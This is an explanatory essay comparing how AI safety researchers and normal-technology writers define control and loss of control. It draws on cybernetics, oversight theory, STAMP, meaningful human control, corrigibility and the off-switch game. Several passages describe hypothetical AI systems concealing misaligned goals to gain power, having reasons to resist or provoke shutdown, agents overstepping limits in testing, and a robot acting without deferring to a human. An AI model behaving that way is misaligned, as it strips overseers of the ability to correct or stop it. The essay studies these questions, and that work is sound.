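# What "control" and "loss of control" mean to AI safety researchers and to normal-technology writers

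## Who disagrees about controlling AI, and about what?

Since 2025 two groups of writers have argued in public about whether people can keep control of artificial intelligence as it becomes more capable. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people did not intend. Normal-technology writers expect societies to govern AI much as they came to govern earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. Both names are loose labels. Both groups use "control" constantly but often mean different things by it.

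In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They described AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argued that staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) went further that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that limiting the harm an AI system can do, even when nobody can be sure of its goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

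Many safety researchers say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about such systems for about two decades, applies this doubt to present technology as well. MIRI's short memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* calls for new scientific and technical breakthroughs. It says many experts believe that, without them, a rogue superintelligence would destroy its host nation and every other. People outside research also use the phrase. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, refers to machines "that nobody knows how to control".

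So one side says that control needs no breakthroughs, and the other says that it does.

### Two texts from one month

The safety text that people most often contrast with Narayanan and Kapoor's is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which came out twelve days earlier, on 3 April 2025. It presents a fictional timeline in which an American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who did safety research at MIRI; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it readable. They wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", the second because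 they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

The scenario in *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast, though an odd one. In an interview with AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland explained that vague stories are more likely to come true, but a detailed one commits its authors to specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, its authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median dates were somewhat later.

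Narayanan and Kapoor were both at Princeton when they wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and were already known for their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In June 2025, Prospect magazine compared the essay with *AI 2027* and called the essay important, "if much less hyped". "AI as Normal Technology" is less of a forecast than *AI 2027* and more of a general outlook, and Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they did not try to answer the large literature on superintelligence point by point. The essay does not dismiss AI, despite what its title suggests. They later said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have signalled what they were arguing against.

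People continued to pair the two papers. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a keynote address to Italian political scientists, mentions that the columnist Ezra Klein used them to represent two different positions. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepted the role a little warily. "Circumstances seem to have cast us as foils", it wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply that disputes six of the essay's theses.

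Views differ within each camp. MIRI holds that developers now have very limited ability to control AI systems. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI near human level "remains controllable", and that measures limiting what it can do are invaluable at that stage because they buy time. These allies disagree substantially, unless they mean different things by "control". Among normal-technology writers, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Somebody who expects offices and hospitals to adopt AI slowly may still fear a takeover. Some critics reject both camps. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, rejected the "normal" label without joining those who fear superintelligence.

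### The words in dispute

Much of the argument concerns AI agents. An agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, while a simple chatbot gives one answer and waits. *AI 2027* gives the example of coding systems that act more like employees than assistants, taking instructions over a workplace chat and then making substantial changes to a program by themselves.

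Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their case on the gap between AI's capability (what a system can do) and its deployment (putting it to use). They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many opportunities to step in. For example, they noted that some 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

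The AI Futures Project answered that this argument is about the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts may be slow, it said, but the most aggressive users set the pace. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the AI companies, which face few obstacles to using their newest models for their own research. In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which agents overstepped their limits during testing, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise before wide deployment.

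Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The Knight Institute essay distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions directs the system. When a system is misaligned, nobody has bad intentions and the system does what its design or instructions specify, but those did not capture what the developer or user wanted. The essay's example is a robot that ignores traffic laws when somebody sends it to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible".

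The phrase "what people intend" doesn't specify which people. In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, three of the *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. This joint text defines alignment as getting AI to behave in line with "our values and expectations". An AI that helps a fraudster acts in line with its user's intent but not with anyone else's values. Under the essay's definition this is misuse, but under the joint text's it could count as misalignment.

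The joint text also defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. The authors call this "humans in the cloud" for short. They all agreed that AI before strong AGI is a normal technology, but that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived within a decade.

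They disagreed about when to expect it, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, also disagreed among themselves. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen both said 2031. By the time of the joint text, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date. They doubt that anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed.

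Superintelligence is the most contested of these terms. Safety researchers use it to mean AI far more capable than any human. The Knight Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" calls the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because humans, animals and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. It argues that what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have always gained power through tools, and AI is now one of those tools, so on this view the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them.

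The AI Futures Project responded with an old joke argument against "super-sized machines". Size is not one quantity either, since length, weight and volume can rank things differently, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The joke rebuts the charge of incoherence, because a vague scale can still have clear cases at its far end. It does not rebut the point about power, because a very clever system with no access to anything cannot do much. How long it would stay without access is a separate question.

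A third usage of "super intelligence" comes from politics. According to Amber Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligence'?* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". The word would then cover systems that already exist.

### The normal-technology thesis

According to the Knight Institute essay, "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that AI today is a tool, and that it isn't useful to think of it as a humanlike mind or a separate species. The prediction is that, in the foreseeable future, AI's economic and social effects will be transformative but take decades, and control will stay mainly with people and organisations, whose work will increasingly consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. The prescription is that governments should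 treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, work to find out what the risks are, and build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They should avoid drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence, because those would concentrate power and make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

"AI as Normal Technology" says that humans can and should remain in control of AI. "Can" is part of the paper's description and prediction, and "should" is part of its prescription. Many safety researchers accept the "should" but not the "can", because they want humans to stay in charge but doubt that humans will manage it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, present their prediction as a median outcome without giving it a probability, and they decline to look beyond the world of advanced AI that they describe. They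 also expect that if they are wrong, they will be "wrong wholesale".

Their views have since changed. By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and said they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They distanced themselves from people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. But they still hold that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability, and that alignment is only one part of a broad set of defences.

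### The takeover worry

The other side worries that AI companies will use AI to speed up AI research until they build a system that outperforms people at everything that matters. Its makers would have written down how they want it to behave and trained it accordingly, but, as *AI 2027* stresses, they would have no way to check whether the training worked. They could only observe that the system had behaved well so far. If its goals differed from theirs, gaining power would help it reach those goals, and so would hiding the difference until nobody could stop it.

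Narayanan and Kapoor agree with safety researchers that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and that capability can lead to power and power to loss of control. The two sides disagree about which step to prevent. Safety researchers who share the outlook of *AI 2027* doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they hope to rely on alignment instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the systems from gaining power.

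Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI catastrophe between 10% and 20%, but said that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that such numbers are guesses, since they argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are based on neither past cases nor a precise model. This does not mean the risk is small. People who run AI companies are worried too. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

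### A phrase in laws and headlines

This disagreement matters more because the vocabulary has spread beyond specialists. By late 2026, "loss of control" appears in laws and in AI companies' safety policies, and newspapers use it freely. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double June's total. In November, Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) took its headline from a warning about AI agents by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

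Eleven days after the story about the 300 incidents, Axios reported that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Both stories can be accurate. The observatory collects reports of systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions, and a system can do any of these and still be switched off the same day. The safety report was concerned with humanity as a whole losing control. A legislator who read only the first story would have a very different idea of what a law against "loss of control" should prevent from one who read only the second.

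The two statements at the centre of the dispute are loose in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about people and organisations remaining in control of AI. The safety researchers' claim is about superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone has coherently described. This leaves open whether there is any system, at any date, that one side says people can keep under control and the other says they cannot.

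## What does it take for anyone to be in control of anything?

Engineers, managers and biologists studied control for decades before anybody argued about superintelligence, and their versions of the idea have a lot in common. Writers on AI have used the word more often than they have used the theory. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish first what control is.

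### The feedback loop

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He described control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. A thermostat, the usual example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again. Chin and colleagues call these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. Management textbooks describe much the same loop under other names, in which managers measure what is happening, compare it with what should be happening, and change people's behaviour if the two differ.

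If one step fails, the others usually can't make up for it. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Engineers recognized that a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger could fail in cold weather, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway, and the shuttle exploded in 1986. A truck driver whose brakes fail may see the obstacle, make the right decision and still hit it.

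The decision step also needs some model of the thing being steered, including how it will react. When a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the loop repeats until the speaker howls. This happens even when every component works, because nothing in the circuit corrects for the effect of its own output.

### Requisite variety

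A loop can also work properly but be too weak. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may not cope with a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however powerful the heater is. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) expressed this mathematically as a game between two players, D, which represents disturbances from the world, and R, which represents the regulator. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and R's goal is to make it an "a".

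| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table, R always wins by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Now suppose D has nine rows, R still has only three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep the outcome the same, R must switch to a new column whenever D switches to a new row. After three rows, R has no new columns left, and reusing one gives a different outcome. So R can at best reduce nine disturbances to 9/3 = 3 outcomes.

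Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". If one measures it in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, and the result is his law of requisite variety:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Once R is responding as well as it can to a fixed set of disturbances, it can narrow the outcomes further only if it has more responses to choose from.

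A controller can sometimes manage with less variety than whatever disturbs it. People often quote a stronger version of the law that rules this out, and which would make a quick argument that humans can't control anything cleverer than themselves. Heylighen and Joslyn explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) that the stronger version leaves out buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without responding to each one. Their formula subtracts a further constant for buffering. They mention a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

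Ashby allowed for this himself, using the examples of a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell makes many kinds of bites and blows almost harmless, and it works without any information about them. The fencer wears no armour, so he has to watch his opponent closely and meet each move with a suitable response. Limits on what an AI system can reach are more like the shell, and people who watch it and respond are more like the fencer. Ashby's law constrains the fencer's kind of defence much more than the shell's, so it can't settle by itself whether people can control systems more capable than they are.

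### Setting goals and reaching them

Ashby's regulator starts with a goal that somebody else has chosen, but Chin and colleagues think that choosing the goal is part of control too. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls tomorrow's sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. Someone who wins the lottery has reached a goal, but without controlling the draw. They leave it to the context and to whoever sets the goal to decide how plausible and how reliable is enough.

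They give four conditions for being in control. Someone must be able to set and change goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop must have enough variety to deal with the situations that arise. The goals of the parts must also fit the goal of the whole well enough.

A thermostat meets the middle two conditions but not the first, since a person chooses the temperature. A deadlocked parliament may have ministries that work well and still be unable to decide what they should do. Changing goals matters as much as setting them. Chin and colleagues imagine a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, who can save the holiday by booking a later flight. A tourist who insists on the original route and flight can lose the whole trip by missing that flight.

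Their main example for the condition about parts is a delivery company and its drivers. The company doesn't need drivers who share all its aims. A driver may dislike the company's plans or spend every evening learning the guitar, as long as the parcels arrive. Problems arise when goals interfere with each other, as when one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output.

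This condition is in tension with the one about variety. A driver with wide discretion can find a way around a closed road, but can also do something the company never wanted. A driver who must follow a fixed route is more predictable but less useful when the road closes. Chin and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to maximize both. Anyone who gives an AI agent a broad task faces the same choice.

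Some social theorists would object to the whole approach. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside, only disturb it and see how it responds. They call control a "fantasy" that is collapsing. The reply is that watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it is already control, if it reliably gets the desired result. That seems right, but how reliably it does so varies from case to case. Companies get parcels delivered this way every day, whereas few governments can steer public opinion as reliably.

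### Whose control, and over what?

Suppose a delivery company's driver steals a truck and everything in it. The driver has set a goal and achieved it, so the driver is in control, but the company has lost control of that delivery. If a driver skids off the road instead, the driver may lose everything, while the company sends another truck and the parcels arrive a day late. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers at once, the company loses control of its deliveries too. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

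They use the Titanic as an example. If the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but saved the ship. It opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers would probably have reached New York, though later than planned. Some did reach it, and so achieved their most important goals despite losing their luggage and being delayed. The claim that "humans are in control" is therefore incomplete without saying which humans, and what they are in control of.

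Their other main result is that losing control of a machine differs from losing control of what one cares about. Most writing on AI is about whether people can still constrain what the machine does. Chin and colleagues start from things like a reliable food supply, good company and decent services, and ask whether people can still get them. For example, courts could lose the ability to decide cases properly if enough people flooded them with AI-generated fake evidence, even if every program did exactly what its user asked and every user could switch their program off. The courts would have met more disturbances than they could handle, without any AI system having gained control of them.

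Conversely, a company may lose control of one faulty machine, replace it and carry on. So evidence about one kind of loss doesn't automatically apply to the other. Chin and colleagues note that people often assume, without explaining how, that losing control of the machine leads to losing control of the rest. The assumption may still be correct for a sufficiently powerful machine.

Under their definition, loss of control is an everyday event, as they readily admit. It happens when people miss trains and when governments lose elections. The definition is too broad to separate a nuisance from a disaster, so they distinguish the two by whether anyone can recover from the failure.

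### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Laws and company policies often blur the two, calling for "human oversight" of AI as though someone who watches a system must also be able to stop it. In the paper's usage, control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight mostly comes afterwards or works through policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, a programmed limit on the dose a medical pump can deliver is control, while reviewing records, hearing appeals and reporting accidents are oversight.

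Some oversight prevents harm, but only by triggering some form of control. An alarm is useful if the person who hears it can stop the machine in time. Manheim and Homewood draw here on Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards, which adopts an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone can oversee a business for years without that capacity.

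Adding a person to a process may provide neither oversight nor control. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anybody to supervise. AI-written changes to a complex program may come slowly enough to read, but often even the program's developers don't understand what the changes will do. An employee whose whole job is to approve what a computer has already decided provides only what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of human oversight.

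Whether people control a process or oversee it depends partly on what one counts as the system. On an automated production line, human inspectors at the end might reject faulty goods. They help to control what leaves the factory if they are part of the system, but if the system is only the machinery, they oversee it after the event. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the description, but want it stated clearly.

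Liability is harder to classify. They count it as oversight because a court awards damages after the harm, but Chin and colleagues count incentives among the ways a company controls its drivers. Both can be right, because a lawsuit comes too late to control the accident that caused it, but the prospect of lawsuits may give a society some control over how often companies let such accidents happen.

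### An invented example with 500 agents

The difference can matter a lot. Suppose a company runs 500 AI agents, and each takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as paying refunds or changing customers' records. That makes 100,000 actions a day, and if one in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take 10 harmful actions a day.

Suppose first that the company relies on reviewers, who check a random 1% of actions shortly afterwards and recognise every harmful one they see. They check 1,000 actions a day and catch 0.1 harmful ones on average, or one every ten days. The other 9.9 a day go unnoticed. Now suppose the company has no reviewers and instead sets permissions that block 99% of harmful actions before they take effect. Then 0.1 a day get through, the same number that the reviewers caught.

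The company could hire more reviewers, but checking every action at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours a day, the full working day of more than 200 people. They would still catch harmful actions too late unless the agents waited for their approval. The small sample is also misleading, because in about half of all weeks the reviewers would find nothing wrong even though the agents had taken some 70 harmful actions. Ashby judged a thermostat by how little one could learn about draughts and cold water from its temperature record, since a good thermostat keeps the record flat whatever happens. But a flat record is evidence of good control only if the thermometer takes readings all the time.

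If permissions also stopped 1% of harmless actions, the company would lose about 1,000 useful actions a day, roughly a hundred for every harmful one prevented. Somebody also has to know what to block, and the reviewers can help with that. In 100 days without permissions, they would find about ten harmful actions, which might show where the agents tend to go wrong. Once the permissions were in force, reviewers checking the same 1% sample would find a harmful action that had slipped through only about once in three years, so random checks would be a very poor way to find the remaining gaps.

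Both figures of 0.1 rest on the assumption that errors do not adapt to the checks. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but much less so for an agent that acts strategically, a case Chin and colleagues leave for further work.

Whether the company with permissions is "in control" depends on what the remaining action does. Most shops can tolerate one wrong refund every ten days, but if a hospital wrongly deleted a medical record that often, the patients affected certainly wouldn't find it tolerable, and the hospital probably wouldn't either.

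### An organisation as a control structure

Somebody has to write those permissions, read the reviewers' reports and decide how much harm is acceptable. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to analyse such arrangements as a whole. She told the engineering magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the trouble lies in a system's design and in how its parts interact. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

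An analyst who uses STAMP draws the organisation as a hierarchy of controllers. Each level places constraints on the one below and gets feedback from it. After an accident, the analyst looks for constraints that were missing or not enforced, and for feedback that never arrived. Leveson (2012) analyses a friendly-fire accident this way in *Engineering a Safer World*. She begins with the events and the people controlling the aircraft and weapons, then turns to the mission director and the operators of the radar planes, and ends with the higher levels of control.

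Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt the method to AI. They use its companion technique, STPA, which looks for hazards before anything has gone wrong. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify instructions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about through the controller, the equipment that carries out its instructions, the process under control or the sensors. Barrett and colleagues stress that the whole system may be dangerous even if every AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

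In the invented company, for example, the reviewers might send their findings to a manager who has no authority over permissions. Everyone would be doing their job, but the findings would not affect the permissions.

The diagram can extend well beyond a company. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, puts an AI agent at the bottom, then the company's monitoring and research, then its leadership, and at the top the regulators, courts and insurers meant to restrain companies. Its author, who modelled loss-of-control risks for the British government in 2024, asks whether each level can sense, understand, decide and act. A regulator may have good information and strong legal powers but too few people to interpret that information. It may also be too slow. Leveson warns that safety standards "can take years to develop or change", which is a serious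 weakness if AI companies release new models every few months.

Barrett and colleagues worked out the method only for a simple structure with one controller. They left out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves, did not try to address alignment, and call it an open question whether the framework would apply to artificial general intelligence at all. The essay adds that it might not, because a capable agent, unlike factory machinery, could influence the levels above it.

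### Meaningful human control

A STAMP diagram can show where a constraint was missing, but philosophers have been more concerned with whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for the result. They use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Starting from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions, they arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

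They call one of them tracking. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would be different if the reasons or facts were. They illustrate the failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. It was relying on the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

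On this view, control depends more on how the system would behave if things changed than on who is touching the controls. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with classic engineering theories, which emphasise the causal link between a controller and a machine. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has a causal link to the weapon but no meaningful control over it.

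The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it (Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who defers to a collision-avoidance system in a split second relies on checks that engineers and inspectors should have made long before. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators were to blame. Kozlovski says that Uber could not have satisfied tracing just by designating the driver as responsible, because the driver would also have needed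 the right training and a realistic chance to act on that responsibility.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system may follow the reasons of designers, lawmakers or others instead of its user's. A self-driving car that refuses to break the speed limit can therefore be under meaningful human control even if its passenger wants to speed. The two also accept that a system can meet both conditions and serve bad ends. This leaves open whose reasons should prevail. Kozlovski adds that even if everyone agrees which reasons count, those reasons may not favour any single action, and then it is unclear what a system tracking them would do.

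Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem. If that is right, a system must be aligned to some degree to be under meaningful human control, much as the delivery company can control its deliveries only if its drivers' goals roughly fit its own. Manheim and Homewood's kind of control doesn't require alignment, so someone who can reliably cut a machine's power, whatever its goals, has control over it in their sense but may have none in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's.

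## What do AI safety researchers mean by control?

Many AI safety researchers use "control" to describe what a machine is trying to do as well as what people can do to it, because they have long worried that a machine could have a reason to avoid being turned off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how easy this would be with a machine that pursues a goal. A machine can't finish a task once somebody has turned it off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on. This applies even if nobody programs the machine to want to survive, which some people think would make it trivial to turn off.

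### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people built it. He cited learning programs for checkers that could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The programmers had lost the ability to foresee a program's moves, although anybody could still have stopped it in the middle of a game.

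Speed worried him more. He thought people could probably work out what any machine is doing, but perhaps only long after it has finished. An operator may therefore have a working off switch and not know when to use it. He compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

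In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in once it has started, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want. A roughly right purpose may be enough if people can correct the machine later. Much of the later disagreement among safety researchers is about how often people will still be able to step in.

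### Limits and motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its usual name, the "control problem", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes it as a case of what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose aims may differ from its own. Investors who fund AI research have this problem with the researchers, and can use ordinary remedies like contracts and supervision. The control problem is the one the researchers would then have with a superintelligent system.

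He sorted the solutions into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by confining it, running it on inferior hardware or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do. The designers might write down its goals directly, teach it to keep to a narrow job, or have it work out which goals they would have chosen on reflection. They might also start with something whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human brain, and extend its abilities.

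Bostrom counted both capability control and motivation selection as control, although he expected capability control to help only temporarily. Capability control resembles Ashby's tortoise shell, which works whatever the attacker is trying to do. Motivation selection has no counterpart in Ashby's game, because his regulator can't change the disturbances themselves, whereas AI developers can at least try to shape a system's motivations.

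Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019) is mostly about machines' motives. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the book's problem of control is how to make sure that very capable AI dependably does what people intend and what is good for them. Russell often illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. He thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. In this usage, controlling a machine means almost the same thing as aligning it.

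### A machine that accepts correction

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues named a more modest aim, corrigibility. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its goals may give it reasons to resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Russell's short explanation of those reasons: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Soares and his colleagues studied a system with a shutdown button. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), they wanted the system to shut down when somebody presses the button, and not to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents the system creates should also be corrigible. Otherwise, the system should do its normal work.

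Meeting all these requirements is hard. Suppose a system scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. It does better if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 20, it does better if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing it. If both scores are 10, the system has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and his colleagues examined more careful versions of this approach. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recounts that they proved none of their designs met the requirement about new agents, and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

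Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* made some progress with a method meant to work for any goal. The method satisfies every requirement except the one about new agents, which needs an extension. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops one of the requirements, the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. The paper also treats the problem as dependent on circumstances, because people don't always want a system to respond to shutdown requests in the same way. For example, an autopilot that any passenger could turn off in mid-air would be very dangerous.

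Andrew Critch and David Krueger centre their definition of control on the off switch. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes control from comprehension, which is understanding how a system works and what it will do, and from instruction, which is telling it what to do. Control is the ability to "retain or regain control" of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. The definition is circular, but the idea is clear enough. Unplugging a machine counts as control because it overrides every other instruction. This meaning is closer to Manheim and Homewood's than to Russell's.

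### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for a way to give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. They modeled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first and is considering an action. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

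Suppose, for example, that the robot believes its action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The human can usually tell which it is, but makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
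| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she errs with probability e, stopping good actions lowers the expected value by 8e, and allowing bad ones lowers it by another 4e. Deferring is therefore worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third.

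Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. Her decision is valuable to the robot because it carries information about which is true. If she pressed the switch at random, say half the time, deferring would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

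The calculation uses the robot's estimate of the human's error rate. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time. A robot that knows this will defer, because deferring is worth 6.8. If the robot wrongly believes that she errs 40% of the time, it will value deferring at only 3.2 and go ahead without her. The switch, the human and her judgement are the same in both cases. In this game, whether she is in control depends on what the robot wants and believes, including its beliefs about her.

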